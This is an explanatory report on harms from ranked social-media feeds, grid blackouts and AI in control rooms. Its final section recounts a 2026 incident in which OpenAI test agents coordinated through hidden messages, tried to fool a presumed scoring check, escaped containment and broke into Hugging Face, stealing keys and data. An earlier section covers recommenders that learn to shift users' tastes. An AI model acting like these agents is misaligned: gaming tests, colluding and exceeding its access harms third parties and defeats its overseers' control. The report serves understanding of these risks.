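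How much ranking itself contributed is the hardest part to establish. Amnesty relied heavily on leaked documents in which Facebook's staff acknowledged that recommendations and ranking for engagement helped hate speech to flourish. According to one document, more than 70 per cent of the views of a video of Wirathu came from the system suggesting it to people who had just watched something else. That is direct evidence of amplification, but it dates from 2020. The 2018 weights also came too late to explain the violence of August 2017, although Facebook already ranked posts by predicted engagement at that time. Facebook has not published data showing how often ranking in 2017 brought anti-Rohingya posts to people who would not otherwise have seen them. The UN mission did not try to measure the effect of Facebook posts on the violence and called for an independent study of it.

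Ranking probably made incitement travel further, but nobody can say how many deaths would have been avoided without the ranking. Even a small contribution to a crime of this size would be far worse than any harm the trading failures caused.

### What ranking adds to a feed

Experiments can isolate the effects of ranking better than historical cases can, though only in calmer places. In February 2023 Smitha Milli and co-authors had 806 Twitter users rate posts from their ranked feed and posts that a chronological feed would have shown them. Among political posts, 62 per cent of those in the ranked feed expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed's posts overall, but not its political posts. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to what users wanted from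 political content, the area that worries critics most.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected about 270,000 posts from each of two feeds, one ranked and one chronological, after Elon Musk renamed Twitter as X. Posts in the ranked feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Political activists appeared 27 per cent more often in the ranked feed, and news organisations 58 per cent less often. Conservative posts were 20 per cent more likely to appear there, and liberal posts 3 per cent more likely.

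An earlier audit points partly the other way. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) had people use each timeline for a week. They also found less news in the ranked one, but suggested that the remaining news was politically more moderate. These findings are compatible because a feed can contain fewer and milder news articles and still have more angry posts from activists.

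### Whether the feed changes minds

The largest experiment found almost no effect on opinion. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and co-authors worked with Meta to switch a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. The study, published in *Science* in 2023, analysed about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Users on the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, though those on Facebook saw less incivility. But their political views, dislike of the other party and knowledge of politics did not change measurably.

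X let users choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one, so Gauthier and colleagues could test the effect of switching in either direction. They paid people to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25 per cent of those moved to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president was also higher among those who moved, at 41 per cent compared with 33 per cent. An index of all the political questions moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small shift. Party loyalty and dislike of the other side did not change.

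Switching the ranking off had no such effect. The estimate on the same index was 0.02, with a margin of error small enough to rule out a reversal as large as the original shift.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, changed much less of the feed. They recruited 1,256 X users to install a browser extension, which used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democratic principles. For ten days, the extension showed some people fewer of these posts and others more. According to the version that *Science* published in 2025, seeing fewer warmed people's feelings towards the opposing party by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale, and seeing more cooled them by about the same amount. Seeing more also made people sadder and angrier straight away.

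Several things explain why the results differ:

- Switching ranking off may come too late. On X, people who moved to the ranked feed began following conservative activists and kept following them. Their chronological feeds then contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Almost everyone in the Meta study had already spent years with ranking.
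- A chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook it brought less incivility but more untrustworthy content, and those effects may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the hostile posts.
- The surveys asked about different things. Party loyalty hardly changes in a few weeks, while an opinion about this month's news might.
- The platforms were in different states. Chhandak Bagchi and co-authors pointed out in 2024 that Meta had changed its normal ranking around the election to suppress untrustworthy news, so the comparison group in the Meta study had an unusually cautious version. X had a new owner with strong political views.

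The result from X also has weaknesses. Only about 1,200 of the participants had started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that feed may respond differently to ranking in ways the survey did not measure. Gauthier and colleagues controlled for characteristics such as age and education, but not for personality.

All three experiments probably underestimate the harm, because they changed the feeds of a few thousand readers and left everybody else's alone. The posts available to those readers were still ones that people had written for an engagement formula. If Facebook's weights did make the Polish party turn negative, its negative posts would appear in chronological feeds too, and both groups in an experiment would see them. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) tries to estimate effects on a whole debate instead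 of on individuals. In its model, a chronological feed consistently makes the debate less segregated, an effect that surveys of individuals would miss. Nobody has run the experiment on a whole country.

### Stuart Russell's claim about predictable users

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argued that a system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by learning what a user wants or by changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. He suggested that people with extreme views are more predictable, so the system might push users towards extremes even though it has no concept of politics or of a human mind.

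In a hypothetical case, a user clicks on half of the videos on every topic when the system shows her a mix. If the system shows her only one topic, she clicks on 40 per cent of the first ten videos, then develops a taste for the topic and clicks on 70 per cent of the rest. Over 100 videos, she clicks on 50 if the topics vary and 67 (4 + 63) if the system steers her towards one. A system that maximises only the chance of the next click will never start steering her, because 40 per cent is less than 50. A system that maximises total clicks will steer her whenever it predicts that it will show her more than 15 videos.

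The incentive thus depends on how far ahead the training process counts rewards. In 2022 Micah Carroll, Russell and two co-authors trained recommenders on simulated users whose tastes shifted with what they saw. The recommenders trained for long-run engagement shifted those tastes to make the users easier to satisfy. The researchers could also predict the shifts from past data, and a penalty for moving tastes too far from where they would have drifted anyway removed most of the manipulation while keeping much of the engagement. The result is encouraging for engineers, but someone still has to decide which changes in taste are acceptable.

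Google researchers reported in 2019 that they had tested long-run training on live YouTube traffic. But there is no public evidence that a real system has learned to make people more predictable. Such evidence would be hard to obtain because researchers would have to show that users' tastes changed, that the recommendations caused the change and that the system gained from it. The new follows on X meet part of this test, but people may just have found accounts that suited views they already held. In 2025 Naijia Liu and co-authors published experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. Slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their politics. The exposure was brief, so slow changes over years remain possible.

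If Russell is right, manipulation requires very little intelligence, which matters when comparing the risks of narrow and general systems. His proposed mechanism is plausible and has good support from simulations, but so far very little from real users.

### Harm to children and teenagers

Researchers disagree about whether social media has damaged young people's mental health. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, also a psychologist, replied in *Nature* that most of the evidence is correlational, and that unhappy teenagers may use social media more. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in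 their well-being.

A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. If 2 per cent of teenagers become worse off by a full standard deviation and the rest are unaffected, the average falls by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is hard to detect in a survey. The average may also be small because the harm is small, and researchers cannot tell from the surveys which explanation is right.

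Some of the better causal evidence concerns access to social media rather than ranking. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges as Facebook reached them at different times from 2004, and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. Facebook did not launch its News Feed until September 2006, so comparison with other people's lives seems a likelier cause than an algorithm. In the experiment on X, neither switch changed how satisfied users were with their lives, though the participants were adults with an average age of about 50.

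American courts have had to decide before the research is settled. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from nine. The jurors were not unanimous, but they awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70 per cent, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*.

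Her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her suffering, and the judge told jurors to disregard the content of what she saw, because American law shields platforms from liability for users' posts. The lawyers concentrated on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, Meta blamed a turbulent home life, and YouTube said she had averaged about a minute a day on its short videos. The jury therefore found the design of these products careless and harmful to one person, but it could not consider whether ranking served her harmful material, which many critics consider the main danger.

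The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube appealed days later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A New Mexico jury had also ordered Meta to pay $375 million over harm to children, and Meta contests that verdict too.

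No second verdict has followed in Los Angeles. In late October, Meta settled with the two teenagers in the next trial, as TikTok and YouTube already had (*Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, The Korea Times, 2026). Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled on 2 November for an undisclosed sum. In August, Meta had also reached settlements with nearly every American state and territory. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the total at $17.1 billion, while news reports say up to $18 billion. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) adds that $5 billion of the total depends on similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, and that Meta agreed to change how its apps work for teenagers. The companies still deny that they designed their products to addict children, and thousands of cases remain. Settlements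 this large show that the companies took the legal risk seriously, but they don't resolve any scientific question.

The European Union has targeted the ranking more directly. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok's design in breach of the Act, objecting to its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). The Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook in July. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations less dependent on engagement,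 though *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) describes the legal basis as open to challenge.

On 6 November the Commission added a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You page, the app's main feed, draws vulnerable users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Pressing "not interested" may not help, because the system gives more weight to how long people watch than to what they ask for. According to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, the Commission wants TikTok to stop using watch time as a criterion and rely more on users' stated preferences. That would change the system's objective, which Facebook's staff had found hard to do from inside the company. TikTok says the findings distort how its platform works, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in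 breach of DSA*. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, but it has made no final decision in any of these design cases.

### Ranking with language models

Some platforms have begun building recommenders with the technology behind chatbots. In January 2026, X published code for a ranking model adapted from Grok, xAI's language model. Google researchers have described adapting the company's Gemini model to find candidate videos for YouTube to recommend. These systems are still narrow in use because each does only one job.

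A model that understands posts could make ranking better or worse. Piccardi and colleagues needed one to recognise hostility in real time. A platform could use the same method to demote hostile posts, or to let users say in plain words what they want to see less of. But X's published system still predicts the chance of each reaction and multiplies that chance by a weight. With those weights, a more capable model mainly gets better at predicting what will make people reply.

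## Grid control: two blackouts and the arrival of AI in control rooms

Engineers can usually reconstruct a blackout second by second, whereas researchers still argue about how ranked feeds affect their users. Dvorsky's list of disasters that narrow software might cause began with a grid failure. Two of the largest on record struck northeastern America in 2003 and Spain and Portugal in 2025. AI caused neither, but both involved automatic equipment that failed or did harm, and grid operators are now adding AI to the same control rooms.

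### Who or what controls a grid

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations have to produce it at the moment people use it. Operators also can't choose its route, because current spreads over every available line. When one line drops out, the others pick up its share at once. Several layers of equipment and people, acting at different speeds, keep the grid in balance.

| Time to act | Who or what acts | What happens |
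|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Protection relays | They disconnect a line or generator when current, voltage or frequency crosses a set limit |
| Seconds | Automatic controls | They adjust power stations to hold frequency and voltage steady, and cut off blocks of customers if frequency falls too far |
| Seconds to minutes | Control-room software | It collects measurements, raises alarms and calculates what the next failure would do |
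| Minutes | Human operators | They change power stations' output, switch equipment or order customers off |

A relay measures conditions only where it is installed. It disconnects one piece of equipment to protect it, regardless of the effect on the rest of the grid. Operators therefore follow a rule called N-1, under which the grid must be able to lose any single line or generator without overloading the others.

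Suppose three lines, each rated at 400 megawatts (MW), carry 250 MW each into a city, for a total of 750 MW. If one trips, meaning that a relay disconnects it, the other two carry 375 MW each, which is within their rating. Customers notice nothing, but the grid no longer satisfies N-1, because another trip would put all 750 MW on a line rated for 400. The operator has to cut the flow to 400 MW, either by generating more power inside the city or by disconnecting customers. The North American rule in 2003 allowed 30 minutes for this.

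If no alarm reaches the operator, the flow stays at 750 MW. The next trip overloads the last line by almost 90 per cent, and its relay disconnects it. The power then moves to other lines in the region, which may not be able to carry it. If they trip too, the failure cascades.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

Something very close to this happened in northern Ohio, where a company called FirstEnergy ran the grid and a regional body, MISO, was supposed to watch for trouble. The fullest account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). In local time, the afternoon went as follows:

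- At 12:15 p.m. MISO's model of the grid stopped giving usable results because it lacked the status of one line. An analyst turned off the model's automatic runs while he fixed it, forgot to turn them back on and went to lunch. After a further data error, the model was not fully working again until 4:04.
- At 1:31 a generating unit on Lake Erie shut down, so the Cleveland area had to import more power.
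- Shortly after 2:14 FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working, and nothing on the operators' screens told them so. By 2:54 the main server and its backup had both failed.
- At 3:05 a major line into Cleveland touched a tree and tripped. It was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load.
- At 3:32 and 3:41 two more major lines hit trees, at 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency ratings.
- From 3:39 the smaller lines underneath began to overload and sag. Sixteen of them eventually failed, and parts of Akron lost power.
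- At 4:05:57 another major line, Sammis-Star, tripped without touching anything. Its relay responded to heavy current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit. From there the failure ran across the northeast, and within about six minutes the region had broken into separate electrical islands.

About 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power. Some Americans waited four days to get it back, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada's output fell by 0.7 per cent that month.

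In 2012, Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that about 90 more people died in New York City during the blackout than would be expected at that time of year. Most died from illness rather than accidents, so officials would not necessarily have connected the deaths with the power cut. The estimate covers only New York City.

### How much the alarm software explains

GE Energy, which made the alarm software, needed about eight weeks to find out why it had stopped. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that GE's engineers had to slow the program down to make it fail in the laboratory. The cause was a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of two processes. Two parts of the program wrote to the same block of data at once, which was possible only during a window of milliseconds. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm routine into an endless loop. GE's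 system did not run on Windows, so it could not have been infected by the Blaster worm, which was spreading across the internet that week and which some people had suspected.

GE's Mike Unum doubted that more testing would have caught the fault, since the software had run for over three million hours without showing it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, thought that makers of critical systems kept ignoring a large body of research on how to make software robust. He may well have been right, but FirstEnergy also had no alarm to warn its operators that the alarms had stopped. Such an alarm would have been a much simpler safeguard, and it would have helped whatever the bug was.

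People also missed several chances to notice that the alarms had failed. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages when the servers failed. They restarted the main one by 3:08 but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. A neighbouring utility, AEP, rang at 2:32 to report that a line shared by the two companies had tripped and reconnected. The operators had seen no alarm, so they assumed nothing had happened. They had no wall map showing which lines were in service, and none of them told the computer staff that something was seriously wrong until 3:42.

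Working alarms would have alerted FirstEnergy's operators to the first lost line at 3:05. The second line failed 26 minutes later, within the half hour that the rule gave them to recover. But Sammis-Star did not trip until an hour after the first loss, and the task force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then, about a fortieth of the 61,800 MW that the region lost, could have averted the blackout. It is less clear whether FirstEnergy would have done this, because it could disconnect few customers remotely, it did not routinely calculate what the next failure would do, and its operators had never practised for such an emergency on a simulator.

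The trees were a separate failure. All three lines that hit them were within their emergency ratings at the time. FirstEnergy cleared trees along its lines on a five-year cycle, but investigators found the stump of a 14-year-old tree in the middle of one cleared strip.

The failed alarm was therefore a direct cause of the blackout but far from the whole explanation. If FirstEnergy had cut the trees, the three lines would probably have stayed in service even without alarms. Working alarms alone would have given the operators only a fair chance of stopping the cascade. The task force put most weight on a legal remedy because NERC, the industry body that wrote the reliability standards, had no power to enforce them. Congress made the standards mandatory in 2005.

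### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Ohio operators had an hour to act, but in Spain 24 seconds passed between the first large loss of generation and the whole peninsula's separation from the rest of Europe's grid. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), released on 20 March by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls the blackout the most severe in Europe for more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

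Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which builds the electric and magnetic fields that alternating-current equipment needs. Ordinary, or real, power runs motors and lights. Producing reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power and lightly loaded lines produce it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry little power.

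Voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably from about 10:30 that morning, and power also oscillated back and forth across the grid. The Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations with an agreed procedure, but this also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range. Spain could have lowered the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Staff had disconnected some of these when the oscillations pushed the voltage down, and had to reconnect each one by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

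At 12:32:57 a generator's transformer tripped, and 355 MW of mostly renewable generation in the province of Granada disconnected. Those plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage jumped. At 12:33:16 another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, followed a second later by 928 MW spread over five provinces. Each loss raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect, including rooftop solar panels. By 12:33:21 all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had tripped.

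The blackout cut off all electricity demand in Spain (25,638 MW) and Portugal (5,900 MW), according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. News reports linked several deaths in Spain to the outage, including some from home generator fumes.

Most of the equipment that could have held the voltage down was already there. The rules did not make good use of it:

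- Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts on occasion, while Portugal's limit was 420. This left little room between a permitted voltage and one at which generators disconnect.
- Conventional power stations had to match their target for reactive power at least 75 per cent of the time. The requirement did not specify how fast they should respond to a change, and missing the target cost them nothing. Some did miss it.
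- Many generators' protection settings differed from what the rules required, or met the rules but didn't suit the grid's needs.
- Wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which ties reactive power to output and not to voltage.

A hypothetical solar farm shows why the fixed power factor mattered. The farm absorbs 20 units of reactive power for every 100 MW it produces. If the price of electricity falls and the owner cuts output from 100 to 50 MW, the farm absorbs only 10 units, and the nearby voltage rises. It still absorbs only 10 if the voltage reaches a dangerous level, whereas a plant set to control voltage would absorb more as the voltage rose.

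The last safeguard was automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when frequency falls. It worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Engineers had built it for a shortage of power, and disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* names many interacting causes and leaves the question of blame to national authorities. The panel's 49 members included experts from the Spanish and Portuguese grid operators, although two engineers from unaffected countries led it. The report's technical findings should carry more weight than its silence on liability. Renewable plants disconnected in large numbers and did nothing to steady the voltage, but Spain's rules had not required them to steady it, which complicates the popular argument that solar power caused the blackout. PV Tech's *Combination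 of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) counts 23 recommendations, 13 of them tied to the root causes, and the panel considers the necessary technology ready to install.

### What the blackouts say about automation

Ohio's operators trusted automation that had stopped without warning. Spain had too little automation where it was needed, because people were still switching shunt reactors by hand while relays disconnected power stations in fractions of a second. A general rule such as "keep a human in control" would have helped in Ohio but been useless in Spain.

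The Iberian cascade was also a correlated failure. A generator that disconnects at high voltage protects its own equipment, and does no harm if it is the only one. When hundreds of generators have similar limits and each disconnection raises the voltage for the others, the same setting can black out a country. The programs that sold in May 2010 affected one another in a similar way, but grid operators can't pause a grid the way an exchange can pause trading.

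The Ohio alarm is weak evidence against narrow AI because it only passed on information. The relays and the load-shedding systems make and carry out decisions, but neither learned from data.

Relays spread both blackouts by disconnecting generators early, but they also kept most of the machinery intact, so engineers could restart it within hours or days. A large transformer can take more than a year to replace, so a failure that destroyed many of them at once would cause a much longer outage. That danger is the main reason to take deliberate attacks on grids more seriously than accidents like these.

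### What AI does in grids now

Most AI in grid operation is used for forecasting. Operators need to predict the next day's demand, wind and sunshine, and machine learning is good at finding patterns in weather and past consumption. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, also describes systems that would give control-room staff real-time recommendations so they could decide faster at critical moments.

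A bad forecast does limited damage, because operators keep power stations in reserve. Suppose a region uses 40,000 MW, its forecasts are usually within 2 per cent, or 800 MW, and its operator holds 1,200 MW in reserve. In a heatwave unlike any in the training data, the forecast might be 5 per cent too low, which would put demand 2,000 MW above plan. After using its reserve, the operator would have to buy 800 MW from neighbours or cut that much demand. That shortfall is serious, but the operator can see it coming and respond. The danger grows if neighbouring operators use the same model and all run short at once.

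Advising operators is a newer use of AI. NREL, an American government laboratory, has worked on a language model for control rooms called eGridGPT. In 2025, California's grid operator planned a trial of software that reads and summarises reports of equipment outages. People still make the decisions in both cases. CIGRE, an international engineering association, set up a working group on machine learning in grid operation in 2022, partly because operators face more data than they can take in.

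That is a real problem, and the 2003 blackout shows what can happen when a tool meant to relieve it fails. After FirstEnergy's servers went down, its chart printers kept running and drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and nobody seems to have noticed. A language model working from the same outdated data could produce a fluent summary of a healthy grid, which would be harder to doubt than a flat line. A system that advises operators this way would need to check the age of its data without relying on the model.

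Learned control, in which the software acts by itself, is mostly at the research stage. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has developed HADREC, a real-time emergency control system that uses deep reinforcement learning, a more powerful relative of the Q-learning in the fund experiment. Researchers train such systems on simulated grids, where a program can cause thousands of blackouts and learn from them. France's grid operator, RTE, has run public competitions on the same principle since 2019. Learned controllers are attractive because they are fast, and one might have acted within the 24 seconds that Spain had. But a simulator contains only what its makers thought of. Europe had never seen a blackout from rising voltage, so a controller trained on earlier blackouts might have shed load just as the fixed rules did.

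Machine-learning software also affects grids from outside the control room. Owners of large batteries use programs such as Tesla's Autobidder to decide when to charge and sell. Each battery is small compared with a national grid, but many may respond to the same price at once.

### How operators and officials see the risk

Grid operators describe themselves as cautious about AI. PJM (2024), which runs the largest American grid and was involved in the 2003 blackout, reported that AI had enormous potential but that this would "not be fully realized overnight". Utility Dive reports that utilities have become keener on AI. It quotes a research director at the Electric Power Research Institute, who said that executives who doubted AI five years earlier were now using it in innovative projects. However, his institute promotes such research, and utilities can use AI in a project without letting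 it switch lines.

*Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* focuses on benefits because the US Department of Energy had asked how AI could improve the grid. The department's own assessment in April 2024 divided the risks into four kinds: accidental AI failures, attacks on AI, attacks that use AI, and tampering with the software that AI is built from. The first is the design failure that worries critics of narrow systems. Only the third requires a capable general-purpose model, and it can harm a power company that uses no AI.

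NERC has also documented a danger from the data centres that AI relies on. In July 2024 a fault on a line in northern Virginia caused data centres to switch to their backup supplies, and about 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid almost at once. Voltage rose and operators had to bring it down. The data centres had disconnected to protect their equipment, much as Spain's generators did nine months later. Companies are building many more data centres to train and run general-purpose models, so general AI adds to the risk of a blackout through its demand for electricity, even if no model is used in a control system.

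### General-purpose models and attacks on industrial systems

Attacking a power grid does not require AI. In December 2015 hackers took control of equipment at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off more than 200,000 customers for several hours. Staff drove to the substations and restored supply by hand. The attack took a skilled team months to prepare, so the added risk from general-purpose models depends on how far they reduce the skill and time required.

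Public tests give a partial answer. In March 2026 researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute reported how seven models performed in two simulated attacks. The attack on an ordinary company network had 32 steps. With a fixed budget, a model from August 2024 completed fewer than two of them on average, while one from February 2026 completed almost ten. In the seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the best models averaged between one and two steps. Industrial equipment is often old and specialised, and there is less public material about it for a model to learn from.

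Those scores are already out of date because models have since improved quickly at hacking. They also come from simulations with no defenders watching, which are easier than real attacks. But an intruder usually has to get through the office network first, and models have improved most at that part. In 2026, agents also reached external computer systems without authorisation. The threat to grids from general systems is therefore growing, while engineers know how to fix the kinds of faults that occurred in Ohio and Spain. This evidence does not show that a model could black out a country, and the Ukrainian case suggests that a grid recovers fairly fast if its staff can work it by hand.

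### The EU's two timetables

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general and narrow AI. For narrow systems, the duties depend on their purpose. AI is high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. That probably covers a learned system that disconnects an overheating line to prevent a fire, but not a demand forecast that a company uses only to buy power.

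The maker of a high-risk system must assess its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and keep automatic logs. The maker must also show that the system is accurate and secure, and design it so that a person can oversee and stop it. Several of these duties correspond to failures in Ohio, where nobody was supervising the alarm software and nobody had tested it properly after the restart.

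The duties for general-purpose models depend on the model itself. All developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce systemic risks, such as help with serious cyber attacks, and report serious incidents. If a company builds a control-room adviser on a general-purpose model, both sets of duties can apply, one to the model and the other to the finished product.

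The high-risk duties for electricity were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. It can now demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

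Europe is therefore enforcing its rules for general systems well over a year before its rules for narrow ones in critical infrastructure. The delay came from unfinished standards, not from a judgment that general systems are more dangerous. It gives power companies 16 more months to install AI that may never have to meet the rules, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already in service when the rules take effect, unless their makers change the design significantly.

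Under either timetable, the Act would not have covered the equipment that failed in 2003 or 2025, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as FirstEnergy's alarms and Spain's relays. Europe regulates such equipment through its electricity codes, which ENTSO-E's panel wants changed.

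## AI agents in 2026: dangerous ability or poor engineering

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter. In the largest case, in July, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. No person directed the agents, and OpenAI discovered its part a week after the attack ended. Some people conclude that capable systems have become dangerous in themselves. Others blame faulty rewards and weak containment, which would make the attack a design failure, like Knight Capital's loss.

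### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving hidden data, called a flag, from the target program. The instructions allowed agents to use only one specified weakness, with a warning that any other method would fail. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

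Some of the tasks were impossible. In an August technical report, OpenAI wrote that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. The test's creators estimated that roughly 30 to 40 per cent were impossible. If they are right, models must have passed some impossible tasks without solving them.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It meant them to work alone, but on 8 July some of them, mostly ones with impossible tasks, found a way to leave messages for one another. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.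 Around 700 of them had joined the attack.

About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI's report gave no count, but the company accepted METR's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

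The attack grew out of the agents' mistaken belief about how they were scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without attacking the target. They didn't submit it because, in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring system would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have received full marks immediately. Instead, hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the supposed check, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how it worked.

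OpenAI's report puts more weight on a search for ready-made answers. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classed about 60 per cent as mainly interested in the scoring system and roughly 30 per cent as looking for solutions or other agents' work. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

The break-in began on 11 July. Agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one of these processes to having administrator access to several groups of machines. They copied four private code repositories, some private test data and keys to internal services, including the company's messaging platform. They also misused a customer's account at a second company and a customer's program at a third, and separately broke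 into OpenAI's own research systems.

The known harm is small for a break-in this deep. Hugging Face lost private data and had to replace stolen keys, but the agents' one change to its private code never reached its live service. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. The attack could have been worse, because one agent held a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. In its reasoning, the agent called this a huge ethical risk, and it did neither, though it went on using other stolen keys.

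Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI began looking into odd activity on its own systems after an alert, and on 20 July the two companies found that they were tracing the same stolen keys. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had received several earlier warnings:

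- On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files that it had no way to open. After reasoning for a long time, it tried to get onto the internet and failed.
- By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. An internal team noticed both this and the messages that agents were leaving for one another.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
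- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it, so they rebuilt it and fixed the flaws they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on warnings weeks before the breach. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from a firm that advises security teams, also finds significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it designed that monitoring after it knew what to look for.

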